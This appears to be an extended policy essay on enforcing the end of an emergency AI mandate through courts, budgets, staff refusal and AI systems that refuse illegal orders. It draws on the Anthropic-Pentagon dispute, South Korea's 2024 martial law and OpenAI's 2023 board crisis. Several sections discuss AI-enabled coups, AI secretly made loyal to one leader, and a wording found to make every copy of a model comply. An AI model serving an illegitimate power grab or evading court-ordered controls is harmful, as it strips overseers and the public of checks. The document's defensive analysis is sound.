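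A week later the Pentagon's Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Hegseth had used two laws to designate the company and Lin had ruled on only one, so the announcement was not necessarily defiance of the ruling. The other designation was before an appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

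So the executive obeyed a judge in a dispute that it described as a matter of national security. But it gave up little by obeying, because Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and the Pentagon remained free to change suppliers by lawful means. A government that lost an AI monopoly would give up something it could not simply buy elsewhere.

Lin's judgment also shows that such an order can be directed at the agencies rather than the president. The government argued that she could not issue a declaration against the president. She answered that he was not a party to the case, and that her order would stop the agencies from carrying out his instruction. The agencies had followed it within days, the Treasury by the end of the following week, so control over them was what mattered in practice.

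The appeals court's reasoning is less encouraging, because the majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A holder of emergency control could make the same argument against kill switches, expiring chip licences and the order to hand over its models. Judges who defer to the military on whether to trust one supplier may defer even more when the government says that obeying the order would leave the country undefended.

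### The steel mills and Fiji

The best-known American case of a president obeying such a ruling is *Youngstown*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued Sawyer. On 2 June the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Truman had no authority to seize the mills, and he returned them the same day. The workers immediately began a strike that lasted 53 days.

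Fiji's government lost a far bigger case on 9 April 2009. Frank Bainimarama, the head of the army, had taken power in a coup in December 2006. The Court of Appeal ruled that his government was unlawful and that the president should appoint an independent caretaker to take the country to elections. Bainimarama left the prime minister's office that evening but kept command of the army. The next day the president, Josefa Iloilo, abolished the constitution and dismissed every judge, and on 11 April he reappointed Bainimarama. New decrees barred the courts from hearing challenges to any of this, and the government kept renewing its emergency regulations until January 2012. Fiji held no election until September 2014, when Bainimarama won.

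Truman had much less to lose than Bainimarama. He risked a strike, which he could still legally delay under a labour law he disliked. Bainimarama stood to lose his office, and possibly his freedom if a new government prosecuted him for the coup.

The courts also faced leaders whose military power had different sources. Truman commanded the armed forces because the constitution made him president, so openly attacking the constitution would have undermined his own authority. Congress could have impeached him, and an election was five months away. Bainimarama's power came from an army that had already overthrown one government for him, and Fiji had no sitting parliament.

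Returning the mills was easy as well. Their managers had kept running them, nominally on the government's behalf, so Sawyer's department had little to hand over. If the government had replaced the managers, moved the furnaces to army bases and learned to make steel that nobody else could make, the companies would have needed its help to get their business back.

Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. But they suggest that an AI mandate would be more like the steel seizure if people who don't answer to the holder did the daily work, the armed forces stayed out of the project, and officials who obeyed could go on with their careers. In Fiji, amnesty and other rewards for leaving would also have helped more than a harsher judgment.

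### Repeal, and the veto

A legislature can end a mandate more directly than a court can, by repealing the law that grants the mandate or ending the emergency it rests on. In the United States, either step normally needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. If the president holds the mandate, 34 loyal senators out of 100 are enough to sustain a veto and keep the mandate in force.

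Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a majority of both houses of Congress could end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a different law, that Congress can't take such legal action without presenting it to the president. Congress then amended the act to require a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House of Representatives fell 38 votes short of overriding him. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which the president can do alone by publishing a notice.

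Congress has ended one emergency against a president's wishes, the Covid-19 emergency. President Biden opposed the resolution to end it but signed it in April 2023, when he was already planning to end the emergency a month later.

Legislators may not want to vote on ending an emergency. The 1976 act requires them to do so within a set number of days. In March 2025 the House majority spared its members a difficult vote by deciding that, for certain emergencies behind the new tariffs, no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day. A holder whose party controls the legislature could expect similar help.

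Ending an emergency may also leave the holder's powers intact. Lutnick used standing export law for the order against Fable, so he needed no declared emergency. Congress has exempted decisions under that law from the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency in court. Before granting a mandate, a legislature should list every law the holder could use to continue it, and provide that none of them authorises the project after the expiry date.

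Current proposals could include time limits. Mayer Brown notes that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology, which would make another order like Lutnick's easier to defend in court. Congress could add an expiry date to the same bill. The firm also suggests that the department publish technical criteria in an existing category for newly controlled items. Items normally leave that category after a year unless officials reclassify them or extend the control. The officials who want the control would decide whether to extend it, so a vote by Congress would be safer.

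### From the Army to a civilian commission

Legislation has moved an extremely powerful technology from military to civilian control before. The US Army built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project. After the war, the War Department backed a bill that would have let officers keep a large role in running the programme. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Congress passed a different bill that created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The commission took over the laboratories, the factories and more than 40,000 workers at the start of 1947.

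General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, disputed parts of the transfer to the Atomic Energy Commission, and the armed forces kept asking for custody of the bombs, which Truman refused in 1948. But the Army never refused to hand over the plants. Its commander-in-chief had signed the law requiring the transfer, and the commission would keep making bombs for it. Most of the workers were employed by contractors, so they could keep the same jobs when the commission replaced the Army as the customer.

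A legislature could move an AI project from a defence ministry to a civilian agency in much the same way. This would help if the danger came from the generals, but it would leave the government's monopoly in place. The American government still had the only atomic bombs in 1947, and the new law prohibited private ownership of the material used to make them. That transfer didn't require the president to give up anything, so it is weak evidence about whether a legislature could take control away from a president.

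### Refusing money

The US government may spend only what Congress has granted, and most agencies need a new grant every year. Either house can therefore stop a project's funding by refusing to pass the next grant, and the president cannot veto that refusal. Repealing a law, by contrast, needs both houses and the president.

The project's money is usually part of a much larger bill. In June 1973 Congress voted to cut off funds for the American bombing of Cambodia, and President Nixon vetoed the bill. Congress then attached a cut-off to bills that the government needed in order to keep running. Nixon accepted a deadline of 15 August, and the bombing ended that day. To cut off an AI project in the same way, the legislature would have to be willing to hold up the rest of the defence budget.

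A determined government can find money elsewhere when the legislature withholds it. When Congress granted only $1.4 billion for the border wall in 2019, the White House announced plans to take up to $6.7 billion more from other funds, over half of it from military construction under the emergency declaration. In the 1980s Congress barred military aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but Reagan White House officials kept them supplied using Saudi donations and profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

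Secrecy also weakens a legislature's control over funding, since legislators can't refuse money for a project they have never heard of. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and only a handful of members of Congress knew what it was for.

AI adds a further difficulty because the project can earn its own revenue. Suppose a state project costs $100 billion a year to run. If it earns $30 billion from customers, losing its budget would force it to shut down most of its work. If it earns $120 billion and may keep the money, the legislature's refusal to fund it would have no effect. A project that has already paid for its chips can also keep running for some time on much less money, because it mainly needs electricity, repairs and staff. A budget cut would stop it from buying more chips long before it had to turn off the ones it already has.

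American law partly addresses this problem. Officials who receive money for the government must normally pay it into the Treasury, and they need a grant from Congress to spend it. But Congress can make exceptions, and in 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a consumer protection agency's permanent right to draw funds from the central bank. If the founding law gave an AI project a similar right to its own revenue, Congress could revoke it only by passing another law, which the president could veto. The mandate should therefore send all revenue to the Treasury and make the project apply for its budget each year. It should also forbid payment in kind, or the project could trade AI services directly for chips and electricity.

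Budget control is weakest when a private company holds the AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic raised 325 times that amount, $65 billion, in its funding round in the spring of 2026. The company was far more worried about losing other customers. It told the court that the Pentagon's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, partly because defence contractors would leave. A government that wants to put financial pressure on a company should target its customers and banks, but it needs a law that allows this. Judge Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic.

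### Whether AI weakens the courts

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, argue that AI will strengthen the executive against courts and legislatures unless policymakers act to prevent it. A court can stop an unlawful act only if someone finds out about it and a judge rules before it is complete, and AI makes both less likely.

Government AI agents could act together faster than people can sue. Anyone they harmed would have to seek compensation afterwards, which is hard to win from the federal government and may be inadequate. Even without AI, government officials have acted too quickly for a judge to stop them. On 15 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to turn around aircraft taking deported Venezuelans to El Salvador, but the planes landed there anyway. Appeals delayed his contempt inquiry for the rest of the year.

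AI would also keep secrets better than people do. O'Keefe and his co-authors recall that the public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because people inside the government spoke up. AI systems will not do this by default, since their developers will build them to protect government secrets, so officials may give them the most controversial work. The systems might also act online without revealing that they work for the government, and a judge would then be unsure whom to order to stop.

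For an AI mandate, secrecy seems a more serious problem than slow courts. No court could react in time to a breach that takes minutes, such as copying the weights. But training a new model takes weeks and building a data centre takes months, so a judge who rules in 17 days, as Lin first did, can still interrupt that work if inspectors report it promptly. A faster court would not help if nobody reports the work.

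Courts and legislatures could use AI as well. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could send automatic updates to congressional committees or comply with court orders by design, and whether other AI could audit them without exposing secrets. They also suggest that courts may need better AI early to keep up with the executive. A judge's AI could compare millions of entries in a data centre's job register with its network traffic overnight. If courts had as much expertise as the executive, judges would have less reason to defer to it. The government's whole written case for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk was a four-page memorandum, which Lin refuted, but a holder with superhuman AI could produce thousands of persuasive pages.

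These tools would speed up a judge's reading much more than they would speed up the whole case. Both sides need time to answer, and Lin ruled against the government partly because it had punished Anthropic without giving the company a chance to respond. The court could save time by holding some hearings before the mandate ends, for instance on which computing jobs count as training.

The judge would also be using weaker AI than the holder, or AI that the holder supplied. The mandate could require the holder to give the court's technical staff each new model, to run on computers the court controls, as soon as the holder's own staff start using it. The court's staff would have to test each model for hidden loyalty to the holder before relying on it, and check its most important findings with a model from another developer.

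## Refusal by staff, officials and soldiers

A holder that defies a ruling needs engineers to keep the training runs going, guards to turn inspectors away, and officials to sign the instructions. If enough of them refuse, the ruling takes effect even though the ruling body has no troops. Whether they refuse depends largely on what each expects the others to do.

### Why a ruling with no force behind it can bind

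*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats limits on government as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials keep within a limit out of self-interest if they expect citizens to act together against a breach. But citizens are in different positions, and some may gain from the breach, so they rarely agree on a joint response by themselves.

*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) models the difficulty of acting together against a ruler. The ruler divides a sum of money among the citizens and keeps the rest. Each citizen loses something by protesting, and the ruler falls only if at least *k* citizens protest. One protester cannot remove the ruler, so if all the citizens expect the others to stay at home, they all stay at home. Fearon shows that the ruler always keeps all the money if citizens see only how the ruler has treated them personally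 and nobody notices small protests.

A known election date gives citizens an obvious moment to act together if the ruler cancels the election, because each of them sees the cancellation and knows that the others have seen it too.

An engineer on the holder's staff may have suspected for months that the emergency was over without knowing whether her colleagues agreed. Once the court announces its ruling publicly, she knows that they have all heard it. Deadlines in the order can have a similar effect, because the staff can all see when the holder misses one.

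Suppose a project has 100 staff and needs 40 of them to keep its AI system running. A refusal succeeds if at least 61 people stop work. The numbers below illustrate what each person stands to gain or lose.

| | The refusal succeeds | The refusal fails |
|---|---|---|
| **I refuse** | 2 | −10 |
| **I obey** | −3 | 0 |

Someone who refuses in vain loses her job and may go to prison. Someone who obeyed a holder that later fell may have to answer for it. If *s* is the chance that the refusal succeeds, and one person's choice hardly affects it, she does better by refusing when

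2*s* − 10(1 − *s*) > −3*s*

which means that *s* must be more than two thirds.

Her estimate of *s* depends on her colleagues. If she thinks each of the other 99 has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the rest, the chance that at least 60 of them join her is about 2%, so she obeys. If she thinks each has a 70% chance, it is about 98%, so she refuses. She switches from obeying to refusing at about 62%. The same 100 people with the same values could therefore halt the project or keep it running because of a fairly small difference in what they believe about each other. In practice they would also watch each other, so a few people visibly refusing or obeying could influence many more.

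Soldiers face a similar choice during a coup. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed. Backing the losing side is very dangerous, so they join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore rush to capture the radio station to make their victory look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. A holder could try this by announcing that an appeal has suspended the ruling, or that all the senior engineers are staying. The ruling body should be ready to publish, within hours, which agencies and managers have complied.

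Publicity isn't always enough, though. The Strategy Bridge points out that the 2016 coup plotters in Turkey lost even though they seized the state broadcaster and CNN Türk. It suggests that whether a message convinces soldiers may depend on how legitimate they already think the government is. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, similarly doubts that game theory can explain coups without considering the social setting. So a public ruling gives staff who already object a way to act together, but it will have little effect on staff who think the ruling body is wrong.

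### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television and accused the opposition of paralysing the government. Under the constitution, the president should lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly votes for it (OPB, *South Korea’s lawmakers vote to lift president’s martial law declaration*, 2024). The Assembly could therefore vote to end martial law, but it had no soldiers to enforce the vote against a president who was commander-in-chief.

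The announcement came at about 10:30 p.m., and within half an hour police were keeping politicians out of the Assembly, according to The Korea Times' *Timeline* (2024). At 11:25 p.m. an army general became martial law commander, and a decree soon banned all political activity.

Troops flying in by helicopter needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times, starting at 10:46 p.m., because nobody would give him a clear reason for the flights. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) puts the resulting delay at 40 minutes. According to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*, the helicopters arrived at 11:40 p.m., and by around midnight more than 150 lawmakers were inside, enough for a quorum. Without the delay, the soldiers would have had about an hour to stop the lawmakers instead of 20 minutes.

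Soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building at about 12:30 a.m., while lawmakers' aides piled furniture in the corridors. The session opened at 12:48. A brigade commander later testified that a few minutes after the session opened, the head of the Special Warfare Command told him the president wanted the door broken down and the lawmakers dragged out (Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). At 1:03 a.m. the 190 lawmakers present voted unanimously to end martial law.

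Soldiers began leaving the building at about 1:10 a.m., but Yoon did not give way until just before 4:30. Another officer testified that Yoon had told a commander to keep trying to get in even if the vote passed, and had said that he could declare martial law two or three more times, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*. If that is right, Yoon was ready to defy the Assembly even as his troops were leaving.

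Many others held back that night, often without openly refusing. When a commander wanted to seize the election commission's servers, his legal director and all six of her colleagues objected. The soldiers did not take the servers, which a lawmaker quoted by The Korea Times (2024) attributed to their passive resistance. The same lawmaker said a department head withdrew his people from a joint task force right after the vote without telling their commander. The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly, but Financial News (2025) reported his testimony that by 11:36 p.m. he had decided not to carry out an order to arrest lawmakers.

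Partial obedience of this kind is hard to judge afterwards. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's troops had orders to remove lawmakers, but he told them not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly, and he became one of the heroes of the night. One special prosecutor treated his conduct as passive or as a refusal and did not charge him. In August 2026 a second special prosecutor charged him for helping to deploy troops, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports evidence that he told units waiting at the bridge to leave their guns in the vehicles and take batons. His lawyers say he was deliberately passive. The defence ministry has honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea*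 (2025).

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and the decision is due on 26 January 2027 (Yoon Min-sik, *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made*, 2026). In a separate case over drones he sent into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years in prison on 4 December 2026 (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

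Only one of Yoon's sentences is final so far, a seven-year term that South Korea's Supreme Court upheld in July. He received it partly for using presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The guards blocked investigators on 3 January 2025, but most stood aside when the investigators returned 12 days later with far more police.

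In 1952 South Korea's Assembly passed a similar resolution and the president ignored it, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. So the legal power to end martial law was not enough by itself. In 2024 there were also thousands of people in the streets, and the martial law plan was hasty, so nobody can say how much the refusals contributed. But the timing fits the coordination account well, because the soldiers started to leave within minutes of the vote, hours before the president accepted it.

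An AI project would be a harder case. Lawmakers and citizens could see and film the soldiers, whereas a forbidden training run looks like ordinary work at a data centre. Staff would have to learn from inspectors or each other that the holder was in breach.

### OpenAI, November 2023

Staff can use the same power against the body that is entitled to rule. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal authority to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Soon more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors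 who had removed him left the board.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The staff had therefore taken under five days to overturn a decision that the board had the right to make.

The conditions for joint action were nearly ideal. Staff could see how many colleagues had signed the letter as the list of names grew. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, so they would lose little if the refusal failed. If a job offer cuts the loss in the example above from 10 to 1, a refuser needs a one-sixth chance of success instead of two thirds. The employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

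An order to end an AI monopoly could meet the same resistance. The custodian that receives the holder's model will need people to run it, and in the example, 61 of the 100 staff could make the handover fail by refusing to work for anyone else. They might refuse out of loyalty, because they think the world is safer under the holder, or because their shares will lose value.

The ruling body can reduce this danger in advance. The mandate could set staff pay so that it does not depend on the mandate's renewal, and guarantee their jobs with the custodian. The ruling should also give full reasons. OpenAI's board gave almost none, so employees who might have supported it had little to weigh against what their colleagues and managers told them.

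### Withdrawing labour

Staff can also put pressure on a holder by leaving. The best AI researchers are scarce, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered one of them a package worth more than $200 million. A holder that lost a large share of these researchers would probably find it harder to train its next model. It could still run its current one, because that takes far fewer people and the holder would keep the weights.

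In a competitive market, another company may take over the work that staff refuse to do. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, and the Pentagon continued with other contractors. If the company were a monopoly, no rival could take over the work, so refusal would do more damage. But its staff would also have no rival to join, whereas OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft.

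Many of these researchers are foreign. According to the research group MacroPolo, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Their home governments could try to recall them, but people who have settled abroad may well refuse. A holder that distrusts foreigners may also exclude them first. The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 also covered the company's own foreign employees.

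The Soviet Union recalled its specialists from China in the summer of 1960. About 1,400 of them left within weeks, many taking their blueprints. This disrupted Chinese industry, but China still tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. The specialists had already taught the Chinese a good deal. Whoever held the AI would have a further advantage, because the models can do some of the work of staff who left.

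Recall should work better for staff on secondment, who still have an employer at home. If 65 of the 100 people in the example were on loan from other coalition members, those members could halt the system by recalling them, since only 35 would remain. This works only if the secondees have essential jobs, because a holder could do without staff it had placed in the liaison office.

Protests by AI staff in 2026 have had modest effects. In late February, several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse the terms the Pentagon was demanding from Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. After staff and customers criticized the agreement, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement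 in March, but it stayed in force.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. The resignations drew much public attention, but both companies released new flagship models in November.

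On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Resignations might slow the companies down or alert the public, but they would weaken a later refusal. Suppose 70 of the 100 staff would refuse to help the holder defy a ruling. If 15 of them resign beforehand and the holder replaces them with people who would obey him, only 55 potential refusers remain, and the refusal fails. People who want an order to succeed may do more good by staying until the ruling body issues it, though a holder could use the intervening years to buy their loyalty or move them to unimportant work.

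### When the holder needs fewer people

Refusal works because even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's paper on coups that advanced AI could end this dependence. AI systems that could do the same work might be loyal to a single leader, who would not have to earn or keep that loyalty. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, and the leader could eventually replace even the supporters who helped him take power.

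The three researchers do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because many people will press for systems that obey the law. But they describe scenarios in which it could still happen. In one, an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first in a conflict. A ruling against the head of state would create that conflict. In another, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction, including instructions that prepare for a coup.

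All this assumes AI far more capable than today's and, for soldiers, capable robots as well. But refusal could stop working long before such AI exists. If each colleague has a 70% chance of refusing and the project needs 40 of its 100 employees, refusal is about 98% likely to succeed. If AI reduces the number needed to 30, at least 71 people have to refuse, and the chance of success falls to about one half. Each person refuses only if that chance is at least two thirds, so people who would have refused now obey, which reduces the chance further. If the project needs only ten people, the chance is practically zero, and the holder could also choose its ten most loyal employees.

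AI already does much of the work at the leading companies. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. The company also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

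Neither figure measures how many people a holder could do without. A company where AI writes nine tenths of the code may still stop if the people who direct the AI and review its code walk out. But each of those people now supervises much more work, so a small loyal group could keep more of it going than before. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI able to replace the best human researchers will arrive in 2027, a holder given a mandate then could need few researchers from the start.

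### Jobs that would have to stay human

A mandate could keep people in the jobs where refusal would have the greatest effect. The holder would be free to automate the rest.

| Job | What refusal would stop | How the holder might manage without them |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who approve large training runs | A new, stronger model | Chips that run without approval |
| Engineers who set and test whom the AI obeys | Secret changes to its loyalty | AI that trains its own successors |
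| Data-centre technicians | Repairs, so computing power falls slowly | Robots and spare machines |
| Guards at the data centres | Keeping inspectors out | Automatic gates and drones |
| Officers who authorise force | Attacks on states that enforce the order | Autonomous weapons |

Approval of training runs is probably the best place to start, because only a few people are involved. Suppose the chips run a large job only if three of five named officials sign for it, so that three refusals stop it. If each official has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance of stopping the job is 50%, compared with 2% in the example with 100 staff. The officials can also meet in one room to talk. If the job needed four signatures, two refusals would be enough, and the chance of stopping it would rise to 81%. But two mistaken or corrupt officials could then block the work during a real emergency.

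The holder must not choose these officials itself, or it will choose people who never refuse. The other parties to the mandate could appoint them for fixed terms, and the holder should not be able to dismiss them without the ruling body's agreement. The chips must also be unable to run without the officials' signatures, or the holder could keep running them after a refusal.

Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that governments buy these systems from several independent providers. A rule that soldiers must guard data centres in person would be cheaper and easier to check. Guards who saw inspectors at the gate with a court order could let them in.

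### Protection for people who refuse

Legal protection makes refusal less risky, and as of 2026 several laws provide some. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers to the authorities or to their managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An ordinary engineer who reports that the holder is still training a model after the mandate has ended may meet neither condition.

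An older, broader California law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law or refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a statute, rule or regulation. Federal law gives most civil servants similar protection if they refuse an order that would make them break a law, rule or regulation. Neither provision lists court orders. A refuser might have to show that defying the court would also break some statute, which is a poor basis for a decision she may have to make in an hour.

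Staff of an American project have less legal protection when the ruling against it comes from an international body. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts unless Congress had made it domestic law. An employee who obeyed such a ruling against her own government could lose her job and have no legal claim.

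The main federal whistleblower law does not cover the intelligence agencies. Their staff can report to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees but cannot take a claim of retaliation to court. Other civil servants depend on bodies that the executive can weaken. In early 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the office that investigates retaliation and a member of the board that hears appeals, and the board then went months without enough members to decide cases.

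Soldiers risk the most by refusing. American military law requires them to obey lawful orders, and military courts presume that an order is lawful. A soldier who refuses an order may not find out whether it was lawful until his court-martial.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report breaches of EU rules, but a mandate to hold an AI monopoly might rest on national security law, which is largely outside those rules.

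One clause in the mandate could close most of these gaps. It would bar punishing anyone for refusing an instruction that conflicts with the ruling, and require a fund outside the holder's control to pay the salaries of those who refuse. If that reduced the loss from a failed refusal from 10 to 3, each person would need a 37.5% chance of success to justify refusing, instead of about 67%.

The clause should also cover people who obeyed at first. Colonel Cho faces trial partly for what he did before he held his troops at the bridge, and an official who expects prosecution for the past week's work has a reason to keep the holder in power. The mandate could promise that anyone who stops within 48 hours of the ruling will not be prosecuted for following the holder's instructions up to then, except for violent crimes. If the deadline is public and applies to everyone, each person will also know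 when their colleagues have to choose.

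## Refusal by the AI systems themselves

When AI does most of a holder's work, few people are left who could refuse, but the AI itself could. An AI system doesn't have to worry about losing its career or going to prison, so somebody would have to design it to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to optimise government AI for obedience, ultimately to the president, unless the law requires otherwise.

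A hundred copies of one AI model share the same weights, so unlike a hundred staff, they would mostly make the same decision about whether to refuse. In the earlier example of 100 staff, a refusal is about 98% likely to succeed if each person has a 70% chance of refusing. If the model has a 70% chance of refusing, the project has roughly a 70% chance of stopping. At 50%, the staff would almost certainly fail, while the copies would still succeed half the time, since no copy has to guess what the others will do. But a holder that finds a wording that gets one copy to comply can use it on all of them.

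### Following the law, a treaty or a court order

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents in high-stakes work such as government should serve the people they work for only within the law, and refuse illegal orders. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and think a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

Current models can already read statutes and judgments, so O'Keefe and his co-authors expect future agents to find the law that applies, reason about it, track changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. Earlier legal scholars imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. The law would place duties on the agent directly without making it a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, found a possible precedent for this arrangement in Spain. The usual alternative is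 to sue whoever deployed the agent, but that works badly against governments, whose officials often have immunity. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say that before a government gives agents any power, somebody should verify that the agents obey the law even when told not to.

A law-following agent might still not help enforce a ruling from an international body. Such a ruling may not bind American courts, as in *Medellín*, so an agent that followed American law could reasonably keep working for an American holder.

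*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that would fill this gap by carrying out a state's instructions except where they would breach a particular treaty. States are often reluctant to accept inspections that could reveal secrets, and Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that agents which enforce the treaty on their own government would make agreement easier. The other states would still have to check that the agents were built this way. The agents could interpret the text under the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention, or the treaty could set its own rules and name a tribunal. A mandate should name a tribunal, because the holder has a strong incentive to dispute whether the mandate has ended.

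O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter raise the narrower possibility of government AI that automatically complies with court orders, but only as a question for research. In a simple version, the software that assigns work to the chips would receive a court's signed order directly and pause the job. This suits an order to stop one training run, but not an order to end an emergency. Higher courts also suspend orders, as one did with the trade court's ruling on the import surcharge, so the software would have to recognise a suspension as reliably as an order. Only one named court should be able to pause jobs this way, and a delay of a day or two would leave time for an urgent appeal.

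Work on law-following AI is at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) was not meant to report a consensus.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude toward the values in a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme power illegitimately. It reasons that past power grabs needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, that their refusal could act as a check, and that Claude's refusal could do the same. To judge legitimacy, Claude is asked to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts and elections can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly.

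A holder of emergency control that ignored a court would do badly on process and accountability. But Anthropic sets out no procedure for an operator who insists that the ruling is void. Anthropic's constitution also does not fully cover some of the company's specialised models, and a model for a national emergency project might well be one of them.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's position that its models should not erode civic participation. That position probably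 survived the revision, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI resolves conflicting instructions through a chain of command. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes three roles in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work. None of these roles belongs to a court, and the holder of emergency control might fill all three at once by training the model, building the application and using it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI defends the chain by saying that it values human autonomy and so does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity autonomously.

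O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors note that leading developers also instruct their agents to follow the law. These instructions help when everyone agrees what the law requires. If a holder and a court disagreed, a model trained on either company's document would probably have to decide for itself whose reading to accept.

### A disputed ruling, step by step

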